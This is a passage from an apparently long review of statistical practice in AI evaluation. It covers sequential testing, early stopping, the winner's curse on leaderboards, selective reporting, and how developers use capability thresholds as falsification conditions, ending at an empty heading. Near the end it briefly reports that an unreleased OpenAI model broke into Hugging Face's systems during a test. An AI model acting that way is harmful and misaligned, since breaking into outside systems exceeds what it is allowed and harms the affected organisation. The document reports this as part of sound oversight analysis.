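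A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. It is an e-value if the null hypothesis is a single value, such as q = 0.5, and the prior on the alternative doesn't depend on the sample size. Stopping and rejecting the null when the Bayes factor reaches 20 then gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. With a prior that treats all values of q as equally likely, the Bayes factor for a 28–12 split is 4.8, the same value as the evenly spread bet gives.

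The guarantee can fail if the null hypothesis covers a range of values. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that a Bayes factor is then an e-value only on average over the prior within the null hypothesis, not for each value in it. Suppose the team compares "A is better" with "A is no better" and spreads a uniform prior over each half of the range. The same 28 and 12 now give a Bayes factor of about 170, because most of the null hypothesis consists of values at which B is clearly better, and the data are very unlikely at those values. If the models are in fact equal, this Bayes factor behaves much like a one-sided p-value, and a team that checks it often enough is certain to see it pass 20.

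Patra, citing work by Rianne de Heide, Peter Grünwald and Allard Hendriksen, reports similar failures for some widely used default priors. Patra also notes that special priors restore the guarantee for certain null hypotheses that cover a range. In the simulations in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, stopping at a fixed posterior probability greatly inflated false positives over 20 looks at the data, but using a Bayesian rule with a threshold set by simulation did not.

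The Bayesians are right that, for someone who accepts the prior, the 28 and 12 support the same conclusion about q under any of these plans. But readers of a published evaluation seldom share the team's prior, and they need to know how often a team following this procedure would report a lead that didn't exist. A Bayesian team should therefore also register its prior and stopping rule, and simulate the false positive rate for two equal models before it starts.

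## Simulations and re-runs of early stopping and of picking winners

Researchers can calculate a stopping rule's false positive rate mathematically, but the amount of testing it saves depends on how real models behave on real questions. They estimate this saving with simulations and re-runs. In a simulation, they generate answers from simulated models whose true success rates they have chosen, so they can also count wrong verdicts. In a re-run, they feed the complete results of a real evaluation to the rule in order and note where it would have stopped. These answers are real, but nobody knows the true success rates, so researchers can only compare the shortened evaluation with the full one.

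### Stopping when a score is precise

Pilditch used a re-run to test optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute for ending evaluations early. The software measures one model at a time and stops when the 97% credible interval for the model's score (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is less than 5 points wide. It also ends the evaluation if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking. It applies a similar width rule to each question, so it stops repeating questions that the model answers consistently.

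The test had nine settings, one for each combination of three kinds of score and three levels of performance. For right-or-wrong scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered hard mathematics questions (about 5% right), and GPT-4o answered questions on graduate science (50%) and general knowledge (83%). For marks out of ten and for continuous scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did writing tasks with a length limit of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which made its scores low, middling or high. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, made up of 200 questions asked ten times each. All the trials ran, and optstop recorded when it would have stopped.

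Early stopping would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, 81% on average. Scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. Continuous scores gave the largest savings, about 95%, because each one carries more information than a right or wrong answer.

These savings are relative to a plan that asks every question ten times. Even the quickest right-or-wrong setting took about 320 trials, so an evaluator who had planned to ask each of the 200 questions once would have saved nothing.

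The close agreement with the full run is also weak evidence about new questions, because both scores come from the same 200. For right-or-wrong answers, optstop's interval describes the average over the questions already asked. If a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, as in Miller's example, the choice of 200 questions alone gives a margin of error of 4 points, however often the evaluator repeats them. The interval can also be too narrow for the average it is meant to describe. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% coverage contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch accepts this and describes the rule as guaranteeing the interval's width, but most readers will take "precise to within 2.5 points" to mean more than that.

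Marks out of ten caused a different problem, because optstop estimates the most common mark while the full-run score is the average mark. When Pilditch shuffled the questions and repeated the analysis 45 times, optstop's interval contained the full-run average only 13 times. The savings also depended on the order of the questions, ranging from 57% to 92% in the original order and from 96% to 97% after shuffling.

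Early stopping is riskiest when a model almost never succeeds, because a long run of failures produces a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five, so the actual width must fall below 1 point before the evaluation ends. This safeguard never applied in the nine settings, because the lowest score was about 5%.

Pilditch checked the safeguard separately on artificial data in which 0.65% of attempts succeeded. Without it, the evaluation stopped after 120 trials and estimated a success rate of 2.7%. With it, the evaluation ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But in this check the safeguard applied to any score below 10%, instead of the default 1%. The 2.7% estimate is above the default limit, so if the software uses that estimate to determine whether the safeguard applies, the default setting would not have prevented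 the mistake. An evaluator looking for a rare and dangerous ability should raise the limit or set a minimum number of trials.

### Stopping when one model is ahead

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) re-ran comparisons between two models using Pocock's thresholds, which hold the false positive rate for each pair at 5%. It drew 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models on a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It tested each pair after 600 questions and again after every further 100, up to about 14,400.

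When two models were more than 2 points apart, the method usually skipped at least 60% of the questions. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, it typically used the whole benchmark. About 24% of all pairs were still unresolved at the end.

Close models take many questions to separate because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the lead quadruples the number of questions needed. If a 2-point lead takes 40% of the benchmark to detect, the whole benchmark should resolve a lead of 2 × √0.4, or about 1.3 points, which is close to the 1.2 that Arviv and colleagues observed. No stopping rule can avoid this limit, because it can't add questions to the benchmark.

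An evaluator who doesn't care about small differences can use fewer questions. Arviv and colleagues also tried a rule that stopped when the data showed the models to be within 2 points of each other, so pairs with almost no difference finished early. Pairs about 1 point apart should need the most questions under this rule, because the interval has to narrow enough to exclude either 0 or 2. In another test, which resembles the A-against-B study, a new model had to beat an old one by at least 2 points, and the evaluation also stopped if that became unlikely. This test used an average of 63% of the questions over 100 pairs of strong models.

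Arviv and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions, which separated 55% of the pairs, while theirs separated 76%. Their method could use up to 12 times as many questions, so this doesn't show that sequential testing is more powerful. They acknowledge that a fixed-size test has more power per question. They didn't correct for the number of pairs, so someone who used the method to rank many models would accumulate false positives.

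Increasing the benchmark from 8,000 to 14,400 questions should have narrowed the confidence interval for a model's score by a quarter, but the interval only shrank from 2.9 to 2.7 points. The overall score is an unweighted average of the scores on several datasets, so the smallest and most variable datasets contribute most of its uncertainty, and extra questions from the large ones barely help.

### Robot trials

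Early stopping is worthwhile only if observations are costly, as Dubey and Huo (2026) argue in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*. For any rule that stops early, another rule could wait until the planned end and then give the same verdict. This second rule has the same power and false positive rate, so its only disadvantage is the cost of the extra observations.

Trials take a lot of work in robotics, where a person has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a procedure for comparing two robot policies, the trained programs that turn camera images into movements. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP keeps the false positive rate within 5% up to that maximum. Before the trials begin, a computer goes through every possible pair of success counts at each stage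 and finds the largest set of results at which the evaluator can stop without exceeding the false positive rate allowed up to that stage. The allowed rate rises by the same amount with each trial.

Snyder and colleagues simulated 45 pairs of success rates. STEP stayed within its false positive limit, while an ordinary fixed-sample test repeated after every trial exceeded it. They then applied STEP to results from real robots and a robot simulator. Two of the real-robot comparisons are of a single policy under two conditions.

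| Task | Success rates | Trials run on each side | STEP's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Carrot on a plate, with more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Spoon on a towel (simulator) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
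| Eggplant in a basket (simulator) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulator) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

STEP needed 392 trials per policy out of 1,500 on the three simulator tasks together, compared with 554 for a method based on e-values and 578 for an older sequential method. The e-value method did as well as STEP on the spill and towel comparisons. It fell behind only on harder comparisons, where its protection for studies of unlimited length requires the most extra trials.

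The choice of maximum matters little when the gap is large. When Snyder and colleagues raised the maximum for the towel task from 50 to 500, the stopping point moved only from 19 to 23. But each stopping point in the table comes from a single sequence of trials, and the same trials in another order could have given a different stopping point.

On the carrot tasks, STEP could not distinguish the policies after 100 trials of each, despite observed gaps of 8 and 9 points, which would be large on most language model leaderboards. If the observed rates were the true ones, even an ordinary fixed-size test with 100 trials would detect such gaps only about a quarter of the time, and 80% power would take 450 to 490 trials. Snyder and colleagues likewise estimate that about 500 would be enough, roughly ten times what is usual in robotics. They rightly refuse to call the policies equal. STEP also works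 only for outcomes that are either a success or a failure, so it can't yet score partial success.

### Choosing the next case as well as the stopping point

Optstop, Pocock's thresholds and STEP all assume that the test cases are a random sample. An auditor looking for weaknesses instead chooses each case based on the previous answers. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can establish.

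A failure mode here is a group of inputs that makes up a minimum share of all inputs (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a set threshold. At each step, the auditor may pick any group that meets the minimum share but has to draw the case from it at random, because an auditor who could hand-pick cases could make almost any system look bad. The auditor may stop at any time. Under these rules, a system with no failure modes has at most a 5% chance of failing the audit.

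The test is a bet of the kind described for models A and B. Suppose the threshold is 83% and the auditor bets that the system scores only 60% on the chosen group. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.17, or 2.4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72. If the system's true score on the group is 83% or more, the auditor has no expected profit, so a stake that grows to 20 times its starting value is good evidence of a failure mode. If the true score is 58%, the stake typically reaches that level after about 18 cases.

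Zhou and colleagues audited a language model that extracts details of patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, an automated auditor that learned from earlier answers soon concentrated on the weak categories. A second experiment used science questions and artificially damaged the chemistry answers. An auditor who knew where the damage was could prove a failure in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

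Passing a system is harder. The auditor has to state beforehand how many cases they should need to find a failure mode. After that many cases, a second bet begins, that the auditor is still choosing groups on which the system does well. If this bet succeeds, the system passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than guesswork at passing a system before the stated number of cases.

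A weak auditor can pass a faulty system. In the chemistry experiment, the damaged system frequently passed when the auditor sampled evenly across known groups. These passes were statistically correct, since this auditor's search wasn't finding a failure. A pass shows that the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure that exists, so an audit report should describe how the auditor searched.

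### Why the best of many scores is too high

A team that stops an evaluation when its favoured model is ahead tends to overstate that model's lead. Picking the best-scoring of many models has a similar effect, even if every evaluation runs to its planned end and no score is manipulated.

Let model i have true score τᵢ and measured score Sᵢ, which equals τᵢ on average. The highest measured score is at least as high as the measured score of the truly best model, so on average it is at least as high as the highest τᵢ. The winner's true score can't exceed the highest τᵢ. On average, the winner's measured score is therefore at least as high as its true score, and it is strictly higher unless one model is so far ahead that it would win regardless of luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

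The effect is largest when the candidates are equally good, because luck alone then picks the winner. If N scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best exceeds the truth by the standard error times a factor that grows slowly with N, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. For candidates that all have a true score of 75% on 400 questions, the average excess in percentage points is:

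| Candidates | Each answers different questions | All answer the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

The last column assumes that the candidates' scores on a question have a correlation of 0.73, as A's and B's did. As in a paired comparison, the shared luck cancels out, which multiplies the excess by √(1 − 0.73), or about 0.5. If a team tried ten equally good prompts for model A and reported the best, picking the best would by itself produce more than half of A's predicted 3-point lead over B.

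The size of the search can also decide which of two equally good options wins. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts for A and five for B, and all 25 are equally good. Each is equally likely to score highest, so A wins 80% of the time.

### Correcting leaderboard winners

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the winner's curse on 14 public benchmarks. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, for which they had results from 173 systems. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the systems on those tasks and subtracted the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score in the draw. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to match the full set.

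The draws have to be smaller than the benchmark. In a full-sized draw, the measured gaps between close systems would be about as large as the new sampling error, so the calculation would treat gaps that arose by luck as real. Smaller draws have enough sampling error to outweigh those gaps, so nearly equal systems have about the same chance of ranking first.

Two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both scores to 78.3%. Neither system's first place was secure, since they came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top group, or 29 under their strictest standard.

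The correction lowered the winner's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks, and by more than 1 point on seven. The largest correction, from 86.8% to 82.9%, was on an instruction-following test with 50 tasks and 81 models. As the formula predicts, corrections are largest on small benchmarks with many competitors.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before correction and off by 0.73 after it. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, the average excess fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error for any one winner fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction accounts for the average benefit of being picked but not for how lucky a particular winner was.

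These results cast doubt on many announcements of a new best model. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, which is four tasks out of 500. Xu and colleagues note that seven of the increases were smaller than their 0.9-point correction. This is only suggestive, because the previous leader's score was inflated too. A paired comparison of the old and new leaders would be a better test, but it would still leave the claims in doubt. If the two models disagreed on 10% of the tasks, the margin of error on the new leader's advantage would be 2.8 points.

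### Choosing among prompts

A developer who tunes a prompt also picks a winner, but in private. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two search programs to produce shortlists of prompts for 11 models, with four computing budgets, and then scored the shortlists on separate mathematics and law questions. Its comparison included two ways of reporting the result. One gives the best prompt's score on all the questions. The other picks the best prompt on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores from ten such splits. The table shows how many percentage points each was above the study's reference value.

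| Subject and search program | Best score on all questions | Best prompt scored on held-out questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference in the first column comes from the choice of reference value rather than the winner's curse. The reference value is the expected score of a rule that picks prompts from the shortlist at random, with slightly higher odds for better ones. A prompt that scores 40% is only 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 30%. The reference value is therefore close to the score of an average prompt on the shortlist, and a good prompt should beat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the two effects.

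The last column is a better estimate of luck. Scoring a prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it removes the winner's curse, so the difference between the methods is roughly how much selection inflated the best score. That difference is between 0.7 and 0.9 points in all four rows. It is probably a slight overestimate, because choosing on half the questions is a little more likely to pick a worse prompt.

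Even an inflation of less than 1 point can reverse a close comparison with an untuned prompt. A team with enough questions can avoid the inflation by choosing the prompt on one set, registering it, and reporting its score on another.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

The correction by Xu and colleagues covers only the systems that appear on a leaderboard. If a developer tests many versions and submits the best, the others do not appear in the published results.

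Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred, and counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

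In an experiment on the live site, two identical copies of one of Cohere's models received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They then simulated a company that tests many versions with an average rating of 1,200. They report in one place that testing ten versions raises the best rating by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. More versions can't give a smaller gain in the same simulation, so neither figure is reliable.

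The experiment with identical copies gives a rough estimate of how much chance alone raises the best rating. A margin of 21 points implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of ten identical copies would be rated about 17 points too high on average, the best of 20 about 20 points, and the best of 27 about 22. A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between the versions. In that case the company has found a version that Arena's voters prefer, and that version deserves much of its higher rating. The practice is still unfair to competitors who can enter only one version. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models with several private entries outranked a stronger family with one.

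Simulations like these show what a procedure would do if somebody followed it, but not whether anyone did. Singh and colleagues could count the private versions but had no access to their final ratings, so they could not establish whether Meta published its highest scorer or why it chose the version it did. Re-runs of stopping rules have the same limitation. In Pilditch's test, the software applied a 5-point limit set in advance, whereas an evaluator who liked an early score could widen the limit afterwards without reporting it. To find out how often evaluators do such things, researchers have to compare evaluators' plans with what they published.

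## Surveys of what papers and model reports state

Comparing plans with results requires a published plan, which few language model evaluations have. A simpler approach is to survey published documents and count how often researchers and developers state their uncertainty or name a result that would have changed their conclusion.

### Uncertainty in benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

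The review started with 46,114 papers. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that average covers 30 questions, and some, such as whether a definition is contested, are harder to judge than whether a paper reports an interval. The true share may not be exactly 16%, but it could be a majority only if the reviewers had made a great many mistakes.

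Readers can estimate a rough confidence interval if a paper gives a model's score and the number of questions. A paired comparison also requires knowing how often the two models' results differed, which papers seldom report. Only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions, so these intervals would often not account for bias in how the questions were chosen.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results from 30 organisations. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both developers and outside evaluators had reported scores, the developers gave none of these settings and the outside evaluators gave 17%. Without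 the settings, readers cannot check whether a developer tried several set-ups and reported the best.

The collection also has a field for a link to a pre-registration, which was empty in every record. This is weak evidence that nobody registers evaluations, because Reuel and colleagues filled in their records mostly from existing databases, which may not record registration.

### Claims of superiority in medical imaging

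Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how much the missing statistics matter. They reviewed 347 papers from a 2023 conference on medical image computing, each about either classification (such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease) or segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour). More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method beat earlier ones.

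| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Papers that tested for statistical significance | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a false-claim probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The false-claim probability is the chance that the top-ranked method is really no better than the runner-up, given the published scores and the size of the test set. Christodoulou and colleagues used a prior that favoured neither method. The calculation also depends on how closely the two methods' results agree on the same images. Papers seldom report this, so the researchers estimated it from other data. Higher and lower estimates led to the same conclusion.

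The median gap between the top two classification methods was 1 percentage point. If the methods disagree on 10% of 500 images, the standard error is 1.4 points and the probability of a false claim is about 24%. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting a 1-point claim would take a test set at least eight times the usual size. Segmentation papers did better with fewer images because each image gives a graded score for how well the outlines overlap.

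The 86% means that most of the papers didn't have enough evidence for what they claimed, not that 86% of the claims are false. A claim with a false-claim probability of 24% is still about three times as likely to be true as false. The evidence may be even weaker than calculated, because the calculation leaves out the winner's curse. Christodoulou and colleagues note that researchers often try several models on the same test images and report the best.

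### Capability thresholds as falsification conditions

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a model report, also called a system card, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. Several developers have also set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Tests could refute the claim that a model is below a threshold, but the threshold works as a falsification condition only if the developer says which test results would show that the model had crossed it.

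In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, two of which concern falsification. A report receives one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each where it meets only the minimum.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1(ii), for each test | Say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, or that the test isn't central to the safety assessment | Also give the score ranges that would point each way, a brief reason for them, and whether the evaluators set them before or after the test |
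| 6(ii), for the overall conclusion | Say which results or other evidence could have significantly changed the conclusion | Also say whether the developer registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party |

A score can "rule in" an ability, "rule it out", or do neither. In McCaslin and colleagues' example for criterion 1(ii), a model takes a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a score below 60% rules out expert ability, while a score above 60% is only weak evidence of it, and further tests are needed.

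The example for criterion 6(ii) combines several kinds of evidence. Before testing, the developer tells the British and American government AI testing institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The rule produces a definite result, but a developer could make its model look safer by requiring four conditions instead of three.

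STREAM wouldn't penalise that choice, because it grades how fully a developer reports its tests, not the quality of the tests. Read literally, criterion 6(ii) gives full credit to a developer that names the results that would have changed its conclusion but states that it pre-registered nothing.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports received even partial credit on criterion 6(ii).

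All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they say reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores. They did send their assessments to the developers for comment before finalizing them. The developers published their reports before STREAM existed, so they couldn't have followed it. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the average model report was probably no better.

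The finding concerns only what the developers published, and they may have decided more internally. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" to signal that a model might have reached a capability level. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say how the results would combine into a verdict. An internal condition can guide a company's decision, but outsiders can't tell whether the company changed it after seeing the results.

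Developers have a reasonable case for using overall judgement instead of fixed thresholds, since the tests are new and may turn out to be poor. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so a threshold based on the easier version would have missed the improvement.

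The Gemini report set no threshold and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. If Google had named expert performance as its threshold, readers would have seen that these tests couldn't rule out much. Reed and colleagues ask developers to register an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, and would let them revise it later. This seems a fair compromise, because a developer that revises its conditions openly loses little flexibility.

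### Model reports in 2026

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for later reports, so the 2025 result may not describe current ones. Some reporting has improved. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists rule-in and rule-out thresholds and human baselines among the details in an Anthropic system card.

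*Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, states that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy shifted emphasis from yes-or-no thresholds toward an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic still states whether a model has reached named thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

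In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 and judged that it posed no more CB risk than Mythos 5. To the extent that the verdict on Opus 5 depends on this comparison, the doubt about Mythos 5 applies to it too. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

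*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. Its main criticism is that the conclusion relies on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also disclosed no independent check of this part of its assessment. A developer that relies on expert judgement can still state a falsification condition. One of the five conditions in STREAM's example is that more than half of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards.

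Developers rely on experts partly because many of the automated tests have become too easy for the models. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that builds biosecurity tests, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its tests of biological knowledge. A threshold set at expert level can no longer rule out that such a model is dangerous. If the test is also easier than real laboratory work, passing it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either.

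OpenAI's 2025 system card *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. This reverses the burden of proof, because the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached a threshold

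OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity that became relevant in August 2026. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

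On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

OpenAI made other pauses partly because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).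 It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, so the benchmark was no longer informative. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because its definition refers to "many" systems without giving a number.

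The definition of Critical worked as a falsification condition. OpenAI applied essentially the same wording in September 2026 as in April 2025, and accepted the verdict despite the extra costs and delay. The planned response was much weaker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from 2025, had already pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The framework defined what would start a halt but not what would end it, so OpenAI set the standard for resuming work when it already had a model waiting, and judged for itself whether it had met that standard. The framework puts little constraint on OpenAI, because the company can argue that it complied. In August it had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and by the time it confirmed that level, it considered its safeguards sufficient.

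OpenAI said it slowed down because monitoring, alignment and security have to stay ahead of a model's abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if these fell behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its reason for releasing such models is that they should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework now that models are reaching its highest levels. OpenAI announced the change and judged Astra by the old definition, which eases the usual suspicion about changing a condition just after a model has met it. The test of the new framework will be how OpenAI applies it to later models.

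A published threshold may also not bind the company that wrote it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published before the Astra decision, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove this power. It also asked Anthropic to make its thresholds quantitative and to restore an earlier commitment to pause.

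Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic's explanation concerned what would happen if one developer paused to implement safety measures. In August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. A survey of safety policies would have counted Anthropic's promise as a stated condition in January 2026 but not in March.

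## Pre-registration as tried in machine learning

Since 2019, some machine learning researchers have been trying to make pre-registration more common in their field. They began by asking conferences to judge research plans instead of results.

### Reviewing plans before results

In December 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop that reviewed papers before their authors had run the experiments. In *The pre-registration experiment*, the organisers, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), accepted that public benchmarks had helped the field but objected to incentives that push researchers to "beat the state of the art". A second workshop followed in December 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, its organisers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, added that the field typically rewards only positive results, although every project also produces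 negative ones.

Hofman and colleagues point out that the workshops used the term "pre-registration" for registered reports. Registered reports are much harder to organise because every plan needs qualified reviewers, whereas ordinary pre-registration needs only a third party to time-stamp a document.

PMLR, a series of conference proceedings, published a volume of papers from the 2020 workshop, on subjects from video generation to object tracking. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) reports that the 2021 workshop's website still described its papers as forthcoming in 2023. It found no sign that this workshop, or an earlier one at a computer vision conference in 2019, had changed anyone's practice. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that pre-registration "has not caught on" in machine learning,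 partly because the field moves fast and demands flexibility.

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed pre-registration for natural language processing (NLP), the part of the field that works on text. They searched the main archive of NLP papers and found only four that mentioned pre-registration. They drew up a separate list of questions for each kind of paper. Researchers who plan to reproduce an earlier result have to say what would count as success or failure and how large a margin of error is acceptable. Those who plan to analyse a system's mistakes have to say which mistakes they expect and how they will pick the outputs to examine, since people tend to look for errors where they expect them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports, and urged journals to offer them.

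They hoped that discussion would turn the lists into one general form. Søgaard and colleagues replied to them. But in 2026 Vaccaro was still asking conferences to encourage or require pre-registration and offering a new template, so no earlier form can have become standard.

### Six students and a two-part form

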